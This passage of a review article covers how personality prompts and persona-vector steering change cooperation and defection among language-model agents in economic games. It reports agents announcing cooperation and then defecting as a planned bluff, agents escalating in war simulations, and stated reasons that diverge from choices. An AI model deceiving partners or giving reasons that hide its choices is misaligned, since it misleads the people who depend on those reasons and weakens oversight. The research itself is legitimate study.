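# How personality settings and preference tuning affect cooperation and aggression among language-model agents

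## Background: games, traits and training stages

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives a description of a situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program builds the prompts, carries out the chosen actions and keeps the loop running. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness.

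These agents increasingly deal with one another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites Perplexity's shopping assistant, which makes purchases for its users, and new marketplaces where AI agents negotiate for both buyers and sellers. An agent in such a market can serve its own user faithfully and still help produce a bad result for everyone, because the users want different things. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that most safety research examines a single system at a time. It also describes a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the shared resource survived in only 54% of cases.

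Whether a group of agents cooperates, exploits or attacks could depend on a personality written into the prompt, a change to the model's activations while it runs, or the training the model received before release. Experiments on all three use games from economics and traits from psychology.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and ten times

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who can each go free by informing on the other. In the general version two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, use the payoffs that recur in much of the work on language models:

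| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, if the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns a higher score either way, so the agent doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

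Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. In practice, people don't always defect. Affonso cites a meta-analysis that puts human cooperation in one-round games at about 37%.

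Suppose the same two players meet ten times and the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. An agent that always cooperates collects 30 points. An agent that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Defecting gains it 2 extra points in the first round but loses it 2 in every later round, because the partner copies each defection.

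An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth collects 32, because the partner has no eleventh round in which to respond. If both players see this, both defect in round ten. Their choices in round nine then can't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning extends back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it predicts defection from the start in any game whose last round both players know. It requires each player to be confident that the other will reason the same way, which is a strong assumption. According to Affonso's summary of the literature, people typically still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round. By contrast, when Sakai and colleagues gave GPT-5 no personality, it often cooperated until the last round and then defected.

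The problem changes when nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating until the first defection and never again. Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*) points. Defecting now earns 5 points in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

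*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. The language models in the same comparison mostly did not show this effect of repetition. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50.0%) than with a fixed one (28.0%). So a model that cooperates over ten rounds isn't necessarily responding to the incentives that repeated play creates.

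Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran. It was the simplest entry in the first and beat a field of 62 entries in the second, according to Axelrod's account on the University of Michigan's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*. It never scores more than its partner, but it does well because it draws cooperation from partners who are capable of it and loses little to the others. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for 9 points over ten rounds. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 against the same partner, which scores 50.

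A cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent cooperates, means little unless we know who the partner was. Sakai and colleagues therefore tested each model against fixed opponents, including ones that always cooperate, always defect, choose at random or play tit-for-tat. An agent's exploitability is how often it keeps cooperating with the opponent that always defects.

Larger groups usually play a public goods game. Each member receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members. Suppose four players have 10 points each and the pot doubles. If all give everything, each ends with 20. If three give everything and one keeps everything, the three end with 15 each and the other ends with 25. If nobody gives, all stay at 10. An agent gets back only half a point for each point it contributes,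 so withholding is the selfish choice, just as defection is in the two-player game. People contribute 37.7% of their points on average, according to the analysis Affonso cites.

### Defection, hard bargaining and aggression

Studies of agents often use one word for failing to cooperate, driving a hard bargain and attacking. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, for example, uses "conflict" for any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for any other, where the parties' interests partly overlap. This covers a war, a lawsuit and an overfished lake, although the survey treats social dilemmas, military escalation and extortion under separate headings.

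The word "aggressive" is harder to interpret. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), language models supply strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude. The aggressive strategies from Claude 4.6 cooperate about 30% of the time with cooperative ones and not at all with each other. "Aggressive" here mainly describes a low cooperation rate. Defecting does leave a cooperating partner with 3 fewer points, but no move in the game threatens or removes the partner, and defecting is the only way to avoid getting 0 against a habitual defector.

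Measuring hard bargaining requires a game in which players divide something. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. The measure is the share the proposer offers. In the Nash demand game, both players name the share they want, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Affonso tested 25 models in both kinds of game and concluded that cooperation does not predict demands, since models asked for between 32 and 51% whatever their cooperation rate. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the rest of the paper supports, because Affonso also found that OpenAI's newest models, one of which cooperated least of all 25, offered less and demanded more than Anthropic's. Still, a cooperation rate is a poor substitute for measuring demands directly.

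Aggression, meaning harming, threatening or removing another agent, appears only where the rules allow it. Researchers have to include actions such as a missile strike, a blackmail message or a theft among the possible choices, then record how often agents choose them and, preferably, how severe those choices are. Rivera and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, did this in a simulation where agents ran eight nations. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start, which a Prisoner's Dilemma score could not have shown.

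### The Big Five, and what agreeableness does in people

Most experiments that give agents a personality use the Big Five, psychology's standard five-dimension description of personality. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers discipline and responsibility, and extraversion covers sociability and energy. Agreeableness is the tendency to be trusting, considerate and helpful. Neuroticism is emotional instability and sensitivity to stress. Psychologists measure the traits with questionnaires such as the Big Five Inventory, whose 44-item version asks people to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The format suits language models because a researcher can give a model the questionnaire or write "agreeableness: 5" into its instructions.

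Agreeableness looks like the trait that should matter for cooperation, and some human experiments agree. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, cite Kagel and McGee (2014), who found it a strong predictor of cooperation in a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But Loennqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz (2010), in *It pays to pay*, got a different answer. They had 60 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money and 60 play a hypothetical one. With money at stake, low neuroticism and high openness went with more cooperation. In the hypothetical game personality predicted nothing. (Agents in these experiments normally play for points that buy nothing, which is at least an awkward fit with that result.)

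Sixty people is a small sample, and the neuroticism finding has not held up across the wider literature. In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of people playing economic games. Neuroticism had zero correlation with prosocial behaviour across 115 samples and more than 22,000 people. Extraversion and conscientiousness also had zero correlation, and openness had a correlation of .07. The correlation for agreeableness was .12 across all games, but only .07 in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. A trait with a correlation of .07 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in how people play.

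Other measures predict cooperation better. In social dilemmas, honesty-humility, from the rival six-trait HEXACO system, had a correlation of .18 with cooperation, and social value orientation, which measures how much weight people give to others' payoffs, had one of .28. Thielmann and colleagues caution that the second correlation is partly an artefact, because the usual test for social value orientation is itself a set of game-like choices. A disposition toward aggression correlated at −.15 with cooperation in social dilemmas, based on only seven samples. Even in people, then, aggression and defection are loosely connected at best.

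The economist Eugenio Proto and co-authors sorted people into groups that were high or low in a trait and had them play repeated games. Agreeableness and conscientiousness raised cooperation only at first. Intelligence had a large, lasting effect in games where players had to weigh a quick gain against later losses. Perhaps agreeable people start out friendlier and then everyone adjusts to what their partner does. That would reconcile Kagel and McGee's result with the tiny pooled correlation, though it is a guess. The human studies give no reason to expect that raising agreeableness will produce a large, lasting rise in cooperation. If it does so in a language model, the model is probably following a description of an agreeable character.

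### From base model to released model

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text describes a game between two players, the model continues it as such a document plausibly might. It has not been trained to behave as an assistant.

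Everything after that is post-training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model further on example answers that show the desired behaviour, such as following an instruction or reasoning step by step. SFT can also give a model a persona, such as the formal or jokey tone of a company's customer-service bot.

Preference tuning comes next and uses judgements about which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its scores serve as the reward for training the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared answers, without the second model. Developers can also have a stronger AI model make the judgements instead of people. Many add another round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers,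 mainly in mathematics and code.

van Duijn and colleagues list the aims of preference tuning as socially acceptable answers, no hate speech, fewer invented facts and better adherence to instructions. Treating a rival fairly over ten rounds of a game is not on the list. Whatever preference tuning does to cooperation probably comes about as a side effect, which makes it hard to predict and worth measuring.

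A trained model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. The activations vary with the text, while the parameters stay fixed after training. The final layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token, and so which action the agent picks.

Behaviour can therefore change at three points. Training changes the parameters, which affects every later conversation, and only the developer or someone else with a copy of the parameters can do it. A personality prompt changes the input, and anyone who writes an agent's instructions can use one. Steering changes the activations by adding a multiple of a direction called a personality vector. Researchers usually find this vector by comparing the activations for text that shows a trait with those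 for text that doesn't. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so most steering experiments use small open models.

The effects of prompting and training are not independent, since a prompt always acts on a model that training has already shaped. For example, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* reports that when two aggressive strategies from the same model met, they cooperated 0.6% of the time for GPT-5.4 Mini and 41% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

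## Personality written into the prompt: effects on choices in games

A personality prompt can be a single line. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) used "You are cooperative." and "You are selfish" in ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, where each of five commercial models played against itself. Giving models personalities through prompts goes back at least to Phelps and Russell's *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), in which GPT-3.5 received cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish personas.

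A prompt line such as "You are cooperative" more or less names the action. If the model then picks "Cooperate", it has followed an instruction, and we learn little about personality. Most researchers therefore describe a trait without naming the action.

Researchers have described an agent's personality in the prompt with numbers, words or both. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, gave each agent a score from 0 to 1 on every Big Five trait, with a note that 0.5 is the level of a typical person. Huang and Hadfi (2026), in *Predictive Validity of LLM Personality Reports*, used adjectives for the same five traits. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, wrote five descriptions that run from considerate to ruthless. Leon and colleagues invented people, each with a name, an age and a short life story.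 Sakai and colleagues gave each trait a score from 1 to 5, followed by a sentence explaining what that score means.

### Three OpenAI models in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Before changing any trait, Sakai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a self-report questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, 20 times each and averaged the scores.

| Trait (scale 1 to 5) | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
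|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

All three models score as more agreeable and much calmer than the average person. Sakai and colleagues suspect that the training data favour socially desirable answers. Post-training probably contributes too. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small base models with their fine-tuned versions and found the fine-tuned ones more open, more agreeable and less neurotic on the same questionnaire.

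The models then played ten-round games against five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each condition had 100 trials. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and the objective, which was to collect as many points as possible in the long run. The baseline prompt did not mention personality. In another condition, the prompt included the model's own questionnaire scores and an instruction to make choices that felt natural for that profile. In the remaining ten conditions, Sakai and colleagues set one trait to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values.

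With no personality in the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated fairly often even with the opponent that always defects. GPT-4o cooperated with that opponent less often. GPT-5 cooperated with it about as often as GPT-4o did, but far less often than GPT-4o with the random opponent. The table shows how these patterns changed when the prompt included a personality.

| | Own scores added | Agreeableness set to 1 | Agreeableness set to 5 |
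|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5-turbo** | Much more cooperation with the defector and the random player; slightly lower payoffs | Less cooperation with every opponent | About the same as when other traits are at 5 |
| **GPT-4o** | More cooperation with both, especially the random player; lower payoffs | 0% cooperation with every opponent | Most cooperation with the defector and the random player; lowest payoff of any personality condition |
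| **GPT-5** | Close to 100% with cooperative and reciprocating opponents; little change with the defector | 0% cooperation with every opponent | More cooperation, but a smaller rise than GPT-4o's with the defector and the random player |

The other four traits had little effect. The largest effect among them was in GPT-3.5-turbo, where an extraversion score of 1 slightly lowered cooperation with the defector and the random player.

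The extra cooperation lowers the agent's score. Against a constant defector, each cooperative move loses the agent 1 point and gives the opponent 4 more. Against a random player, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3, so each cooperative move loses the agent 1.5 points, more than against the defector. Sakai and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's larger rise in cooperation against the random player as a sign that it recognises a partner who might reciprocate. That may be what happened, but a random player never reciprocates.

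GPT-5 lost fewer points by changing its play. With its own personality scores in the prompt, it mostly stopped defecting in the last round, which lowers its total against tit-for-tat from 32 points to 30. The prompt therefore made GPT-5 stop exploiting a friendly partner for a small gain, but did not make it keep cooperating with a hostile one.

More strangely, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected constantly when agreeableness was set to 1. This scores well against an opponent that always cooperates, but it earns only 14 points against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, when the agent could have earned 32. An agent pursuing its own interest well would at least try cooperating with them. The two models seem to have been acting out a hostile character, which considerably lowered their own scores.

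*Scientific Reports* later published the study. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, quotes the published version as concluding that the models showed no clearly exploitative behaviour, perhaps because of safety training. This is hard to reconcile with the January version, where two of the three models defected in every round against a partner that always cooperated. However, those two models also defected against every other partner, so their defection was not specific to cooperative ones.

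### Why agreeableness has the largest effect

The wording of the prompts explains much of the effect of agreeableness. Sakai and colleagues described agents with the lowest agreeableness scores as "highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational", and those with the highest as "highly cooperative and trusting". The two moves in the game were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". None of the other trait descriptions mentions cooperation or self-interest. Low conscientiousness, for example, is "highly spontaneous and flexible", which gives no guidance on which move to choose. The agreeableness prompt is therefore closer to "You are cooperative" than it looks.

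The starting scores also matter. A model that started at 4.27 was already described as "generally cooperative and trusting", so raising the score to 5 mainly changed "generally" to "highly", while lowering it to 1 reversed the meaning. (For openness, all three models were already in the top band, so setting it to 5 changed only the number.) The experiment therefore had much more room to reduce cooperation than to increase it. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) similarly reports that adjectives such as "unkind" and "harsh" had large effects, while their positive opposites added little.

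Wording explains only part of the effect, though. Hishiki and colleagues gave their Gemini 2.0 Flash agents only numerical trait scores, with no sentence linking agreeableness to cooperation. When agents remembered one past encounter with each neighbour, the cooperation rate still had a correlation of .55 with agreeableness and −.23 with neuroticism. In people, the pooled correlation between agreeableness and cooperation in social dilemmas is only .07. The games differ, so the two agreeableness figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that the label alone leads the model to act on a stereotype of agreeable people, and that its choices fit the stereotype more closely than those people's own choices do.

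It is less clear why the older models become exploitable. GPT-3.5-turbo already cooperated with a constant defector before it was given a personality, so describing it as trusting strengthened an existing tendency. Sakai and colleagues attribute GPT-5's selectivity to better strategic reasoning. However, they set its reasoning effort to minimal, so it could do little reasoning before each move, and the selectivity must come mostly from its training. With more reasoning, GPT-5 might have been more selective or might have ignored the personality, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two. All three models also come from one developer and differ in many ways besides age.

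### Selfish descriptions in the ultimatum game

Ferraz and colleagues tested a trait that psychologists had already linked to behaviour in economic games. The Dark Factor of Personality, or D, is a readiness to pursue one's own gain at other people's expense, which traits such as narcissism and psychopathy share. At level 1, the prompt described an agent that rarely harms others and values fairness and cooperation above personal gain. At level 5, it described one that ruthlessly pursues its own interests and may even enjoy others' suffering.

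Ferraz and colleagues had 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters play a one-shot ultimatum game over €40. A proposer could offer an equal split or keep €32 and offer €8. A responder always faced the €8 offer. The researchers ran 1,000 agents at each level, in each role and at each of two randomness settings. They compared the more than 400,000 resulting decisions with those of 4,166 people from a study by Hilbig and Thielmann (2025).

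The share of proposers making equal offers fell from 91% at level 1 to 77% at level 2, 42% at level 3 and 17% at level 5. Among people it fell from 90% to 34%, so the models again exaggerated a human tendency. Every model moved in the expected direction, but by very different amounts. Some switched completely from fair to selfish. Others barely changed, such as the smallest Gemma 3 model, which made equal offers 2% of the time across all five levels, and a small DeepSeek model, which made them 94% of the time.

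Responders accepted about 80% of the €8 offers overall. Acceptance rose from 69% at level 1 to 92% at level 3, then fell to 75% at level 5. Five of the models accepted every offer whatever their personality. Personality accounted for 37% of the variation in proposers' choices but only 4% in responders'.

The responders' explanations changed anyway. Across both roles, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest, and the word "cooperation" nearly disappeared. An agent could therefore explain itself as a ruthless person would and still make the same choice as a considerate one, which matters to anyone who monitors agents by reading their stated reasons.

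Ferraz and colleagues think personality matters less when the incentives are plain, since €8 is obviously more than nothing. Another possible explanation is that the personality descriptions leave unclear what a responder should do. A selfish person might take the €8 or reject it out of spite, and a fair-minded person might accept it to be cooperative or reject it to avoid rewarding greed. In a follow-up with five models, Ferraz and colleagues spelled out what each personality level implies for the role, for instance that €8 is better than €0. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance then moved from −.29 to +.46. This fits the second explanation at least as well, since responders followed the personality once the prompt made clear which choice matched it.

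The comparison with human responders is less reliable. Ferraz and colleagues write in their introduction that people high in D accept unfair splits more often, but in their results human acceptance falls steeply as D rises. This discrepancy doesn't affect the figures for the models.

A smaller test covered GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 200 decisions per model in each role. As proposers, both models made only equal offers at levels 1 and 2 and no equal offers at levels 3 to 5. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer. The newer models were evidently no better at acting moderately selfish.

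### Described characters in Split or Steal

A character's life story is less directly related to the choice in the game than any of these prompts. Leon and colleagues wrote 20 characters with life stories, including Beatriz, a psychology student who forgives easily, and Pedro, a car salesman who always thinks of his own financial gain. Four small open models played each character: Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B. The game had the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, with cooperation called "split" and defection called "steal". In each of 15 rounds, the agent and its partner exchanged a few sentences in European Portuguese and then chose simultaneously. The partner was GPT-4.1 mini, with a fixed prompt that gave it no strategy.

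Over 160 sessions, both players split in about 74% of rounds. In fewer than 11%, one player stole while the other split, which leaves at least 15% in which both stole. Mutual splitting was the most common outcome in every group of characters, including the self-interested ones.

The choice of model often mattered more than the character in the prompt. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, so they often played the salesman and the student the same way. The two Gemma models varied more, sometimes playing something like tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

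Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate the characters on the Big Five and sorted them into groups. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, as expected from Sakai's results. But the "analytical" characters, who were high in openness, split least and exploited their partner most, more than the disagreeable group did. The analytical group has only two members, a detached rationalist and a risk-taker, so the finding may be due more to those two stories than to openness.

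The design also limits what we can conclude about characters in general. Every session used a character, so there is no baseline without a personality. The partner was a cooperative language model, which gave a suspicious character few reasons to retaliate. Ministral agents often announced their decision at the end of the conversation, before both sides had chosen.

### Do questionnaire answers predict play?

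If questionnaire scores predicted how agents cooperate, a developer could screen agents with a quick questionnaire before letting them negotiate. The scores from Sakai and colleagues cast doubt on this. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 4.27 on agreeableness, yet GPT-5 cooperated far less with the random opponent in the baseline.

Han and colleagues looked for links between personality traits and behavior in 12 fine-tuned models, using tasks that measure risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of these links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would produce. The largest Qwen model did better than chance, matching the human direction 82% of the time. The researchers also gave some models an agreeable persona. This clearly changed the models' questionnaire answers, but their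 sycophancy changed little or inconsistently.

One objection is that broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared Big Five questions with questions about the exact behaviour under test in 11 models, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a card game. Of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour, three were significant and only one of those had the expected sign. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better, with an average correlation of about .40 outside the test of social bias, which is similar to the figure for people.

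That result held when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues put them in separate conversations, the correlation fell from .47 to −.07 for sycophancy, but only from .67 to .53 for honesty. Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall. It seems that models often behave consistently with their answers because those answers are still in the conversation. Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent across conversations but didn't restore the link between answers and behaviour.

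Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested altruism, which is closer to cooperation, in 24 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum on an altruism scale and chose the altruistic option in 65.6% of forced choices. Andric calls the difference overconfidence, but a position on a seven-point scale can't fairly be compared with a share of choices, since strong agreement with "I like to help" isn't a forecast of helping 77.5% of the time. The correlation between self-ratings and choices across models is more informative. It was .36, which was not significant with only 24 models and is compatible with anything from no link to a strong one.

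Huang and Hadfi gave agents adjective-based personalities and had them play five two-player games of ten rounds each, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent rated itself on a 50-item questionnaire, and other agents that had talked with it rated it on the same questionnaire. Both sets of scores predicted play to some extent, and combining them predicted it best. Observer-rated agreeableness explained 8.7% of the variation in cooperation and 9.7% of the variation in forgiveness, meaning continued cooperation after the other player had defected. Among self-rated traits, extraversion explained the most variation in cooperation, at 4.8%.

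Those shares are small, though 8.7% is well above the 0.5% that agreeableness explains in people. The prompt assigned the agents their personalities, which could have shaped both their questionnaire answers and their play. So the result shows that an assigned personality affects both, but not that a questionnaire can predict how an assistant with no assigned personality will treat a rival.

Results from conversations are similarly mixed. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed agents built on nine open models and then had them discuss the same topics. In the model studied most closely, agents with opposed views agreed less than agents with shared views, as expected. But instructing both agents to hold firm made opposed pairs agree more. Survey answers may predict a broad trend but fail to predict how a particular pair of agents will behave.

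### How far a prompt determines the choice

Hishiki and colleagues simulated a hundred agents that moved around a plane and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever was near. The agents' personality traits were drawn at random around the human average. With the same personalities, they cooperated 90% of the time when they had no record of past encounters, 26% with one remembered encounter per neighbour, and 8% with three. Agreeable agents were still more likely than others to cooperate in the one-encounter condition, but a small change in how much history the prompt included had a much larger effect on the population's cooperation rate.

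Older models did not fully follow even blunt instructions. In a trust game, a sender decides how much money to pass to a partner. The amount grows before it reaches the partner, who decides how much to return. A purely selfish sender in a one-shot game should send nothing. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4 with a selfish persona sent 23% of its money in a one-shot game and 35% in a repeated one.

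A personality prompt usually changed the odds of an action without fixing it, and the size of the change depended on the model, the partner and the history in the prompt. The exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-5, which cooperated 0% of the time at the lowest agreeableness, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which made all-or-nothing offers. In those cases the game offered two options and the description came close to naming one of them. On this evidence, it looks fairly easy to make a recent model reliably uncooperative but harder to make one cooperate more, partly because these models start out cooperative. In the older models, much of the extra cooperation went to opponents who took advantage of it.

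## Personality vectors: changing an agent through its activations

Once researchers have a personality vector for a trait, they can add it to a model's activations in any conversation, without a personality prompt. The general method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which used it to detect and control traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts.

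Agreeableness prompts like Sakai's almost specified which move the agent should make. With a vector, the researcher can strengthen or weaken the trait by degrees without changing the text of the game.

### Building a vector and adding it

The first step is to have the model produce two sets of answers that differ in the trait and, as far as possible, in nothing else. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes Chen's method, in which the researcher writes five pairs of instructions, each with one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. The model answers the same 20 questions under each of the ten instructions, which gives 200 answers. A program records the activations at one layer and averages them over the tokens of each answer.

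Let *m*₁ be the average over the answers that show the trait and *m*₀ the average over those that don't. The personality vector is the difference between the two:

*v* = *m*₁ − *m*₀

Both sets answer the same questions, so whatever the activations encode about the subject matter mostly cancels out. Later, while the model generates text, the program adds a multiple of the vector to that layer's activations *h*:

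*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength. A positive value pushes the model toward the trait, a negative value pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a layer had only three activations instead of several thousand. They average (3, 1, 1) over altruistic answers and (1, 2, 1) over selfish ones, so *v* is (2, −1, 0). The third average is the same in both sets, so steering doesn't change that activation. If the layer produces (1, 2, 3) during a game and *α* = 1.5, the program adds (3, −1.5, 0) and the next layer receives (4, 0.5, 3).

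The same vector can also measure a trait. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of *v* and adding the results gives a score called the projection. In the example, the projection is 0 before steering and 7.5 afterwards.

Some researchers use a principal component instead of the mean difference. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) put a line before each of a set of neutral unfinished sentences, giving the model's personality as either "100%" or "0%" of a trait. They computed the difference in activations between the two versions of each sentence. As the vector, they used the first principal component of those differences, which is the direction along which they vary most.

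Ong and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 3.5 and added them to a broad band of middle layers. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, added theirs to a single layer at strengths from −5 to 5. These strengths aren't comparable, because their effect also depends on the vector's length and the number of layers it is added to.

### An agreeableness vector in the Prisoner's Dilemma

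Ong and colleagues steered Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, in three versions of the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reasoned in writing before each move. In the first version, each opponent always cooperated, always defected or chose at random.

In the second version, the players announced their moves before making them, and the opponent could change its move after hearing the agent's announcement. An "altruistic" opponent matched the move the agent announced, while a "selfish" one always ended up defecting. In the third version, both players were steered copies of Mistral-Nemo.

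| Median rate | No steering | Agreeableness vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability (cooperating with the constant defector) | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgiveness (cooperating once the random player cooperates again) | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation (defecting after the random player defects) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Lying to the altruistic opponent | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Lying to the selfish opponent | 0.70 | 0.10 |

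The starting point helps to explain these large effects. Without steering, the median agent never forgave and always retaliated, so cooperation had far more room to rise than to fall. Sakai's GPT models, by contrast, started out cooperative.

The conscientiousness vector also cut lying, to 0.10 against the altruistic opponent and 0.20 against the selfish one. This is a little surprising, since conscientiousness doesn't correlate with cooperation in people and had little effect in Sakai's prompts. In the sample answers, the agreeable agent's reason for cooperating is kindness, while the conscientious agent's is consistency and reliability.

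The drop in lying that Ong and colleagues interpret as greater honesty might just be the higher cooperation rate measured again. They count a lie whenever the announcement and the move differ, and the natural lie in this game is to announce cooperation and then defect. This is also the most profitable play against the altruistic opponent, and in one sample answer the unsteered model plans it and describes it as a bluff. An agent that always announces cooperation and always cooperates would score zero for lying without being any more honest. A better test would measure how often steered agents that plan to defect say so.

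The payoffs in this experiment are years in prison, so lower is better. If both players cooperate, each serves 1 year, and if both defect, each serves 3. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves 5. Over ten rounds this gives:

| | Agent's years | Partner's years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Both always defect | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Agent cooperates 44% of the time with a constant defector | 38.8 | 16.8 | 55.6 |

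When the opponent always defects, the agreeableness vector moves the agent from the second row to the third. The agent serves 8.8 more years and its opponent 13.2 fewer. Their combined sentence falls because a round with one defector adds 5 years and a round with two adds 6. Being exploited therefore counts as a slight improvement when outcomes are measured by total years.

Two agreeable players served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered ones. A pair can average at most 6 years a round, so the agreeable pair averaged at most 2.4. To average that few, both players must have cooperated in at least 87% of rounds, so one player exploiting the other can't explain the drop.

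Ong and colleagues also report that agreeable and conscientious agents did worst individually. But their individual score is the difference between an agent's years and its partner's, so two cooperators who serve 10 years each get the same score as two defectors who serve 30 each. An agent can score better than its partner only by exploiting it. The result therefore shows that agreeable agents lose to less agreeable partners. Whether agreeableness makes an agent serve more years overall depends on how many of the other agents have the same vector.

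The vector may partly work by making the word "cooperate" more likely, which would be another form of the wording problem in Sakai's prompts. This objection applies less to games that ask for an amount of money. Other researchers have found a direction for cooperation itself in Llama-3-8B.

### Altruism in dollars

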